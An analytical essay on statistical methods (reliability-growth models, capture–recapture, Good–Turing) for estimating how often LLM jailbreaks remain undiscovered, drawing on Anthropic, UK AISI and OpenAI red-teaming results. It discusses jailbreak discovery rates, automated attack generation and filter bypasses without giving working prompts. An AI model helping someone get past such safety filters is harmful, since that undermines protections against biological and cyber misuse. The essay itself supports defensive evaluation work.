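The ranges overlap too much to show growth or decline. If the prototype and the updated filters were equally hard to break, a single success would fall in the public challenge 55 percent of the time, because people spent more hours on it. If universal jailbreaks still turned up once every 3,700 hours, testers of the next-generation filters would have a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Ruling out that rate would take about 11,000 hours without a success.

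Anthropic has other evidence that the newest filters are better. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any method the company had tested. One design change, which lets a filter read a request and its answer together, cut successful attempts by more than half. Ordinary successes are more common than universal jailbreaks, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner, but the two rates don't necessarily fall at the same pace.

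The two competitions also had different rules. The public challenge had fewer questions and an automatic grader that told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions. The number of jailbreaks found in the challenge depends on the criterion. It is one if the jailbreak has to be clearly universal, two if borderline cases qualify, and four if any way of getting all eight answers counts. The estimated time per jailbreak is 3,700 hours with a count of one and 925 hours with a count of four.

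Anthropic did not change the filters during the challenge, yet nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did so in the last two. If participants had spread their effort evenly over the week and the failure rate had been constant, all four successes would fall in the last two days only about 0.7 percent of the time. Participants may have put in more hours late in the week, since Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day. They also had time to learn. Growth models usually assume that each fault's rate stays constant, but a jailbreak of this kind takes days of accumulated insight, so an unchanged system can appear to get worse as participants learn.

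### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the time this takes has risen sharply in some cases. On one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. On another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

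Each time is a single observation, though. If waits are exponential and two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second wait is at least r times as long as the first is

1/(1 + r)

For r = 42, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, this is 2.3 percent. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain, because the 95 percent range for the ratio of the average waits runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

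Even that range overstates the evidence for a trend. AISI offers the pair as an example of progress, and examples chosen for their contrast tend to exaggerate the usual change. AISI also does not say whether the same company made both models. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, so a change of company alone could account for a tenfold difference.

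The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the category of request. According to Davies, the team needed about five hours on one model to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference within a single release is almost as large as the difference between the two models released six months apart.

The total failure rate may understate progress in one category. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak every ten minutes in each of two categories, one of which is biological misuse, for a total of 12 per hour. The developer then makes biological misuse jailbreaks 30 times harder to find. The rate in that category falls from 6 per hour to 0.2, but the total falls only to 6.2. A growth curve fitted to all jailbreaks would miss most of this improvement, which is very valuable to a developer mainly worried about biological weapons.

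The cause of the improvement also fits growth models poorly, because they assume that testers find faults and programmers remove them one at a time. UK AISI attributes some of the progress to faster repair of universal jailbreaks, but also credits extra safety training and new systems that monitor conversations. A new layer of protection is a redesign that might block hundreds of jailbreaks at once. The next large improvement therefore depends on when a company builds another layer, which growth models cannot predict from past discoveries. General capability seems to help little. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack.

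AISI had warned that its report "should not be read as a forecast," and extending its trend gives a poor one. Another 42-fold increase over the next six months would have raised the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak to about 290 hours, but when AISI tested GPT-5.5 for its launch in April 2026, AISI's experts developed one in six hours. That jailbreak was for cyberattack requests rather than biological ones, so the result doesn't prove that progress stopped.

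The six hours also apply to an earlier version of GPT-5.5 than the one users received. OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards afterwards, but AISI could not check the final setup because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI says that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate tests by outside red-teamers. That is evidence about known attacks, and measuring how long it takes to find a new one would have required a new search.

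### Attackers improve too

Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the attackers change along with the models. Over two years of testing, the red team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An hour of expert time also includes whatever the expert's software does in that hour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request. With a faster algorithm, the same hour contains more exposure. As a first approximation,

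hours to a jailbreak = difficulty of the safeguards / strength of the attackers

Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find. Over the next year, the developer makes the safeguards ten times as hard to break, and the attackers' tools become ten times as effective. The next jailbreak also takes seven hours, so someone using a growth model would conclude that a year of patching achieved nothing. If only the tools had improved, the time would have dropped to 42 minutes, and someone using the model would have attributed the drop to the latest release.

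For someone deciding whether a release is safe today, the seven hours are the right figure, because real attackers can use today's tools. To measure the effect of the patches, testers would have to hold the tools constant. They could attack both releases with both sets of tools:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| New release | 70 hours | 7 hours |

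The safeguards improve tenfold down each column, and the attackers improve tenfold across each row. A real experiment might give less regular results, since a new tool may help attackers greatly against old safeguards but hardly at all against new ones.

No public test includes all four combinations. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an Italian comparison of three Anthropic models, comes close to holding effort constant, but it used a newer attacker on the last release, so the safeguards and the attacker changed together.

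Testers can at least measure the effort of automated attacks exactly. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only computation by the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then patched, but the system card does not give the number. Even with that number, GPU-hours would be an inconsistent measure of testing effort. OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power, and its searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary users cannot see.

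The four private organisations that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They also had extra help, because they were told which layer had blocked each attempt, so the result is more impressive than if ordinary users had failed. But without knowing how many hours they spent, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit would be 0.03 per hour after 100 hours without a success, and 0.0003 after 10,000 hours.

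### Old attacks on new models

A developer can avoid the problem of changing attackers by testing every release against the same set of attacks. OpenAI did this with prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused with its outer filters switched off.

| Requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
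|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra is far more resistant to these prompts than its predecessors. On high-risk biology, 2.7 percent of the prompts succeeded against Astra, compared with 94.2 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison favours newer models because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat the older ones. OpenAI acknowledges this and partly guards against it by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which tests whether Astra learned to resist more than the methods of a single attacker.

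The figures don't follow a smooth curve either. On high-risk biology, resistance got slightly worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then improved greatly with Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna less than three weeks after Astra, and they let through about five and ten times as many of these attacks as Astra, respectively. A single curve through all five models in order of release would show a large improvement followed by a relapse. The relapse appears because the last two models belong to cheaper product lines, and a new release is not always the successor to the one before it.

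### Three counts for Fable 5

People disagree about how many jailbreaks even a single release has. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its *System Card* (2026) described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A hacker soon claimed to have broken them, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

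Researchers at Amazon also reported a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By the time access returned on July 1, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreaks reported by then as minor and says nobody had found a universal one. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, had meanwhile catalogued eleven jailbreaks.

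The number of jailbreaks in Fable 5's first weeks was zero counting only universal jailbreaks, one counting the bypass in Amazon's report, and eleven counting everything in 0DIN's catalogue. Each count might be correct by its own definition. 0DIN tests every new model against every technique that has worked before, so its total also includes old techniques that still work, but a growth model needs the dates of new discoveries.

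Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which should make such counts easier to compare. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily attackers can turn them into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain them.

However, the scale complicates measuring reliability growth, because a jailbreak that provides nothing other tools lack scores zero, no matter how well it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak now scores zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The number of serious jailbreaks can therefore fall because rival tools improve, even if the developer patches nothing. Amazon's finding would probably score low for the same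 reason, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to count for a regulator interested in added danger, but a developer measuring reliability growth would also need a count whose definition stays fixed.

### Dated jailbreaks from 2023

The largest dated collection, from Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks that the unchanged filter missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over nine months.

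This measures, on real prompts, the problem of future inputs differing from past ones. A reliability estimate from the first month would have been about 27 times too optimistic by the end of the year. Past prompts predicted future ones better over shorter periods. When Piet and colleagues retrained the filter every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless query in a thousand. This works only if next week's jailbreaks resemble this week's. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter and were not trying to evade it.

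Many of the dates in the collection show when a jailbreak was in use, not when it was discovered. Much of the collection comes from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day with data, Piet and colleagues drew jailbreaks at random in proportion to their votes, so a popular jailbreak from March could appear repeatedly through the summer. A growth curve fitted to these dates would describe what people were using, so the collection is more useful for estimating an operational profile. It also doesn't record how long anyone searched for jailbreaks.

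### Trying to fit a growth model

AISI's three published times are the closest thing to a sequence of gaps: 10 minutes, 7 hours and 6 hours. Suppose, wrongly, that they came from one system with a patch after each discovery. The weighted average from the Jelinski–Moranda model is then

w = (1 × 7 + 2 × 6)/13.17 = 1.44

For three failures, any value above about 1.36 gives an estimate of no remaining faults. That estimate would mean AISI had found the last universal jailbreak, although AISI has found one in every system it has tested.

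Anthropic's three tests lead to a different nonsensical result, in which two closely related models contradict each other. The tests totaled about 8,400 hours and found one universal jailbreak. If participants in the public challenge spread their effort evenly, the discovery came between 5,600 and 6,700 hours. With only one discovery, the Jelinski–Moranda model always estimates that no faults remain. The Goel–Okumoto model estimates a falling failure rate only if the discovery comes in the first half of the test, before 4,200 hours. Since this one came later, the model's best fit is a constant rate of one per 8,400 hours and an unlimited supply of jailbreaks.

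Better records of each test would be more useful than additional tests of the same kind. Anthropic published the days on which participants cleared the last question, but not the total hours all participants had spent by then. With those hours, an analyst could check whether the failure rate really rose during the week or whether people worked harder at the end.

Hours spent on failed attempts matter as much as hours spent on successful ones. AISI reports how long its experts took to break a system, and so far they have always succeeded. If they ever give up after 50 hours, the record will have to list the time to a jailbreak as more than 50 hours. Leaving out the failed attempt would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Developers may be tempted to do the opposite and publish thousands of fruitless hours while saying little about the quick successes.

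Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to handle. Four people cleared Anthropic's challenge, but the published results don't show how many different weaknesses their jailbreaks exploited. A fault is whatever one patch removes, so the developer can check whether the four jailbreaks share a fault by patching one and retrying the other three.

The attackers' skill may be the largest gap. Suppose only 5 of the 183 people in Anthropic's first competition could find a universal jailbreak, and they worked the average 16 hours each. The test then contained about 82 useful hours instead of 3,000. Finding nothing in 82 hours shows only that such an expert needs at least 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. That is close to the times AISI reports, so the competition's result and the institute's quick successes may be consistent. Davies mentions that AISI also worked with Anthropic on this family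 of filters and found a number of attacks.

Better records may already exist in private. Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart several successive versions of its filters, and used the vulnerabilities they found to strengthen them. Growth models were designed for this alternation of finding and repairing. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", perhaps more failures than the 24 in Lyu's textbook record, but it gives no hours or dates for them.

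## Estimating what is unseen without a growth curve

Growth models depend on the timing of each failure, which developers seldom publish for jailbreaks. Other methods use simpler data, such as the total hours of testing or the number of times each kind of jailbreak has turned up, to estimate what attackers have not yet found. They don't require choosing a curve, but they have their own assumptions.

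### A limit on hidden faults

Testing usually reveals faults with high failure rates, and faults with very low failure rates do little damage if missed. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* uses this to calculate the highest failure rate to expect from the faults that remain after testing.

As in Miller's formula for unequal faults, a fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after an exposure t is its rate φ multiplied by the chance that it is still hidden:

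φ × e^(−φt)

The slope of this expression with respect to φ is (1 − φt)e^(−φt), which is zero when φ = 1/t. The largest possible contribution is therefore

(1/t) × e^(−1) = 1/(et)

where e is about 2.718. After 10,000 hours of testing, the worst fault to have started with is one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average, because it has a 37 percent chance of still being there. A fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours would do more damage, but its chance of staying hidden is less than 1 in 20,000. A fault with an average wait of a million hours would almost certainly stay hidden, and would hardly ever matter.

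Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(et), N initial faults leave an expected failure rate of at most

λ ≤ N/(et)

With N = 100 and t = 10,000 hours, the limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. For a frozen release, this is the highest rate at which faults that have not yet appeared could be expected to cause failures. Known but unpatched faults would add to that rate.

The limit applies to an average over many such programs, so a single program can exceed it. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 would stay hidden, give or take five, and the actual failure rate would exceed the limit roughly half the time. Real faults have different rates, which makes the limit pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. In records from a telephone switch,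 the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum given by their formula.

### What the limit requires

The formula needs a value for N. For ordinary software, analysts might estimate N from the program's length and the usual number of faults per line. For the telephone switch, Bishop and Bloomfield set N at one and a half times the number of known faults, which is easier to do after years of use than before release. A language model has no comparable line count, and N also depends on whether analysts count prompts, techniques or weaknesses.

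*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows that the average of the plausible values of N is enough to calculate the limit. But for jailbreaks the plausible values might run from ten to millions. In the invented example of eight jailbreaks in 65 hours, assuming 22 faults at the start gives a limit of 0.12 per hour, about the average rate at which the attackers had been finding them. Assuming 1,000 gives a limit of 5.7 per hour, which is correct but too high to be useful.

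The formula also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a bad repair matters little in the long run, because a fault added at time s can contribute at most 1/(e(t − s)), which soon approaches the limit for an original fault. The argument is weakest just after a patch. Ten hours after a patch is installed, a single new fault could contribute 0.037 failures per hour, ten times the limit for all 100 original faults after 10,000 hours. If programmers need to see d failures before they can find the cause, the limit becomes Nd/(et).

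Finally, the system's use has to stay the same. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with three parts of equal length. Every run uses the first part and then one of the other two. Testers choose the second part 99 percent of the time and the third part 1 percent, whereas users choose each half the time. Users therefore run the third part 50 times as often as testers did, and the limit for the whole program rises 17-fold. Attackers who move to a kind of request that the red team barely tried would have a similar effect, but nobody can count how often each "part" of a language model runs.

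### Two red teams

In capture–recapture, ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects is one catch.

Suppose two red teams attack the same frozen release separately. The first finds 30 jailbreaks, the second finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If it has also found 40 percent of all the jailbreaks, its 24 finds imply a total of

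N = 30 × 24/12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so an estimated 18 remain unseen. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 58.6, with a 95 percent range of about 42 to 75. The low end of that range is about the number already found, so the data are compatible with nothing being left to find.

Both the estimate and its range assume that the second team is as likely to find a jailbreak the first team missed as one it found. Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools will break this assumption. If the release had 100 jailbreaks, independent teams would both find about seven of them, and the estimate would be roughly right. If common habits led both teams to find five more of the same jailbreaks, the overlap would rise to 12 and the estimate would fall to 60.

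Unequal difficulty has the same effect even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose the release has 200 jailbreaks, 20 of them easy and 180 hard.

| Jailbreaks | Number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 180 | 14 | 10 | 0.8 |
| All | 200 | 30 | 24 | 12.0 |

The teams again find 30 and 24 jailbreaks, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But 158 jailbreaks remain unseen instead of 18, and the true total is far outside the 95 percent range. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy jailbreaks, so it mainly shows how thoroughly the teams have covered the easy ones.

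The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an earlier comparison between a list of citations by label and a list of citations by name. Authors need only one way to cite a result, so the lists overlapped little and the estimated total was inflated. Red teams that divide the work between them would create the same problem. If a developer patched the first team's 30 jailbreaks before the second team started, the overlap would be zero and the simple formula would give an infinite total.

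*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how hard such errors are to notice. The study used several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In a live experiment, the 95 percent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20 percent more of the actions that one of them could not record. The range barely widened, but it then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to check the assumptions by examining how the logs work, because the estimate itself does not show when they are wrong. For red teams, this would mean examining their training, tools and instructions.

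Capture–recapture estimates how many distinct jailbreaks a frozen release has, or at least how many teams like these could find. Like any count of faults, the estimate does not give a failure rate. The 18 unseen jailbreaks would add 0.0018 failures per hour if each took an average of 10,000 hours to appear, and 0.18 per hour if each took an average of 100.

The total could serve as N in the worst-case formula, but only if it is not too low. If the two teams had worked 1,000 hours between them, N = 60 would give a limit of 0.022 per hour, while N = 200, the number of jailbreaks in the table, would give 0.074.

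### Kinds seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate does not need the total number of faults. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next draw from a population will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose attackers make 5,000 attempts on a frozen release and 50 succeed. Analysts sort the successes into ten techniques. Six of these appear 18, 11, 7, 5, 3 and 2 times, and the other four appear once each. The chance that the next success will use a new technique is about 4/50, or 8 percent. Since 1 percent of attempts succeed, about 0.08 percent of all attempts, or 1 in 1,250, should succeed with a technique nobody has seen.

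Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula as a test that leaves out each of the 50 successes in turn and checks whether its technique appears among the other 49. Four successes fail this check because their techniques were seen only once. Any of the 50 could equally well have come last, so 4/50 estimates the chance that a success following 49 others uses a new technique. That chance is slightly lower after 50 successes, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

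Random error matters more in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n for n draws. With 50 draws, the typical error can therefore reach 11 percentage points, which is more than the estimate of 8 percent. Larger samples reduce the error in percentage points, but an estimate of a very small chance can still be wrong by a large factor. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can prevent such errors without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are.

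People often want to know how many new techniques will appear, which is a different question. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes three problems: the chance that the next draw is new, the number of new kinds in a further sample, and the total number of kinds that exist. Forecasting a further sample is feasible when it is no larger than the first. For much larger samples, Eriksson assumes that rare kinds follow a power law. The predicted number of new kinds is then

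S × [(1 + r)^a − 1], with a = f₁/S

where S is the number of kinds seen so far and r is the size of the new sample relative to the old one. With ten techniques, four of them seen once, the formula predicts about 3 new techniques in the next 50 successes, 15 in the next 450 and 53 in the next 4,950. The long forecasts depend on the power law, so they bring back the difficulty of choosing a growth curve.

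### Fuzzing and search that learns

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the code, or the error it triggers, is its species. If many paths have been seen only once, the fuzzer will probably keep finding new ones, but if almost none have, the tester can consider stopping.

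Böhme tested this on six programs with the fuzzer AFL, for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. This was encouraging because AFL adapts its search to what it has already found, whereas the Good–Turing estimate assumes every draw comes from the same population.

Later work found a more serious problem with adaptive search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it learns. Estimates designed for a search that does not learn therefore greatly understate the remaining risk.

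*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three estimators for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two were too high by average factors of about 70 and 33. Errors this large would make it hard to decide when to stop fuzzing.

Lee and Böhme also corrected an error that would affect jailbreak counts. One input can reach many pieces of code for the first time. In their example, the first run reaches 23 pieces, so the usual formula gives an impossible probability of 23/1. They instead count the runs that reach at least one piece of code seen only once. Attack conversations often combine several techniques, so analysts should likewise count the conversations that contain a technique seen only once.

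Attackers who learn can also make the estimate fall while the model stays the same. Suppose the attackers in the example succeed another 450 times using only their most successful technique. The four rare techniques are still the only ones seen once, so the estimate drops from 4/50 (8 percent) to 4/500 (0.8 percent). This may be a fair forecast of what these attackers will do next, but a different group could find new techniques as quickly as before.

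Automated attackers narrow their search in this way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that the attacks aimed at each harmful behaviour became 37 to 39 percent less varied over 12 rounds of learning, while their success rate rose. The exact figures are somewhat unreliable because the researchers ended each run once diversity had fallen far enough, and part of the decline reflected changes in the length of the attacks.

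### A bound for the next user

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the Good–Turing formula to the decision to release software. In their version, each draw is a user's encounter with a defect during beta testing, and s is the number of defects reported exactly once. They argue that s/n is a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed.

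Beta testers meet defects roughly as often as other users would, whereas a fuzzer's results depend on how it generates inputs. Ten defects behind an obscure menu may therefore add less to a beta test's estimate than one on the sign-in screen. Similarly, an estimate from a red team's attempts on a language model would apply to that red team, while one from a sample of real conversations would apply to users.

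The theorem models defects as draws from an urn containing some ordinary colours and a reservoir of endlessly many colours so rare that no two draws from it match. A defect seen at least twice must be an ordinary colour. A defect seen once could be either, but assigning a group of such defects to the reservoir gives a higher likelihood. If s defects together have probability Q, treating them as separate ordinary colours gives a likelihood of at most (Q/s)^s, while assigning them to the reservoir gives Q^s. For the four techniques seen once in the earlier example, the reservoir gives a likelihood at least 4⁴ = 256 times as high. With all s defects assigned to it, the most likely size of the reservoir is s/n.

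Some defects that appear once are really ordinary ones, so s/n is too high on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested this only on simulated data. One simulation had 20 equally common bugs:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
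| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

Their word "bound" is therefore too strong. A developer has only one sample, and with 25 or 50 encounters the estimate was below the true value nearly half the time. They suggest adding a margin for sampling error, but a margin that holds for every possible population is very wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates such a margin from McAllester and Ortiz. With 50 successes, it would raise the estimate from 8 percent to about 82 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 successes, the margin would be about 5 percentage points.

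The bound needs no operational profile and no guess at the number of defects, but it assumes independent draws from an unchanging population of users. It also needs a record of every encounter. In a public list of bugs, most defects appear once no matter how many people encountered them, so s/n would be close to one. The simulation counts only encounters with bugs, so a developer who wants the share of all users affected would also have to count the users who encountered none. In the jailbreak example, including those users changes s/n from 4/50 to 4/5,000.

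Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider defects that users can't reach until another defect is fixed. They argue that these need no separate treatment, since the users who would meet a hidden defect can't outnumber those who meet the one blocking it. This holds only until the blocking defect is fixed. Suppose 40 percent of users crash at sign-in, and the next page would also crash for them. The sign-in defect appears in many reports, so it adds nothing to s/n. Once programmers fix it, those 40 percent of users all meet a new defect. The bound therefore applies only to the release that was sampled, and each patch requires a new sample.

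### Uses on language models

No published study appears to have applied the worst-case formula, the Good–Turing estimate or capture–recapture to jailbreak counts. Theodoro mentions two related uses of capture–recapture, one to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was and another to count labelling errors using several language models as judges. The second produced valid ranges, but they were too wide to improve on a simple count.

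Good–Turing methods have been used more often to study what language models know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the formula in a theoretical argument about facts that appear only once in training data. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each model for theorems many times, checked the answers against reference works, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem appeared. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

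The same steps would work for jailbreaks, with a judge to check that each answer is harmful and analysts to group the successes by technique. A release in which attackers have found fewer techniques might turn out to have more left to find. But Li and colleagues projected their counts to 100 times as many answers as they had sampled. Eriksson notes that without assumptions about rare kinds, the multiple of the sample size that such forecasts can reach grows only with the logarithm of that size. For the 600,000 answers per model that Li and colleagues used, the logarithm is about 13. Their projected totals are therefore more useful for rough comparisons than as counts.

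Red-team studies usually report other measures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists unique vulnerabilities per unit of time, the number of threat categories covered, severity, false alarms, reproducibility and novelty. These measures describe what the attackers found. To estimate what the attackers missed, researchers would also need to publish how many independent attempts found each vulnerability, counting the duplicates they normally discard.

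Even a good estimate of unseen techniques would not measure harm, because each technique counts once no matter how dangerous the answers it produces. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to conditions that rarely or never came up when a machine-learning system was tested. It also defines a version that multiplies the probability of each condition by the harm that condition could cause. Using this version for jailbreaks would require estimating the harm from techniques nobody has seen.

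Known techniques can also do more damage than unseen ones. In the example with 50 successes, an estimated 92 percent of further successes would use a technique already on the developer's list. Most of the harmful answers will probably come from these known techniques as long as the release stays frozen.

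## What testing since the last patch can show

A patch changes the system, so earlier tests measured a different version. The strictest response is to discard those tests and count only attacks on the current version, much as the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as new. As Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993, a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, so the only way to trust a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

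### Even odds of lasting as long again

Suppose attackers have spent t₀ hours on the current version without success. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by giving every possible rate the same weight beforehand. Multiplying that flat prior by the chance of the record, and scaling the result so that the total probability is one, gives

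p(λ) = t₀e^(−λt₀)

A version with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives the chance of no failure in that time:

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

Under this model, after any period without a jailbreak, the next period of the same length has a 50 percent chance of passing without one. After 100 hours without a jailbreak, the next 10 hours have a 91 percent chance, and the next 1,000 have a 9 percent chance. A developer who wants a 95 percent chance of a month without a jailbreak needs 19 such months first, with attackers working equally hard throughout, and few developers leave a release unpatched for that long.

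The classical 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, applied earlier to Anthropic's filter tests, needs no prior. It is about 3/t₀, or 0.03 per hour after 100 clean hours. The flat prior gives the same limit, since it leaves a 5 percent probability that the rate is above 3/t₀. At that rate, the chance of another 100 clean hours would be only 5 percent. The figure of 50 percent is higher because it averages over all possible rates and gives most of the weight to lower ones.

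Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, because it gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as much weight as one between 0 and 1. They therefore also asked what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the assessor already gives the program a 46 percent chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only four percentage points.

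### What a growth model saves

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a growth model could save by predicting the repaired program's failure rate from the earlier repairs. They used NASA's target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. For a program that handles ten inputs per second, that means about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input.

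They used data from Nagel and Skrivan's debugging experiments. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters on average. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But testers would have to find the 23rd fault before repairing it, and that alone would take about 340,000 years. Running the final version until it failed once would take about 1.4 million years, so using the growth model shortens testing by a factor of four. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input per minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the last fault would take 19 to 66 years.

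The model saves little testing time because it replaces only the last step, the wait for the next fault after the final patch. If each jailbreak takes four times as long to find as the one before, a developer who wants the next one to take 1,000 hours must first find and patch one that takes 250 hours.

Reliability targets for resisting jailbreaks are much lower than those for aircraft, so testing the current version directly is feasible. If skilled attackers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, that would show with 95 percent confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. This takes more work than a growth forecast, but it tests the latest patch instead of assuming that it worked like earlier ones.

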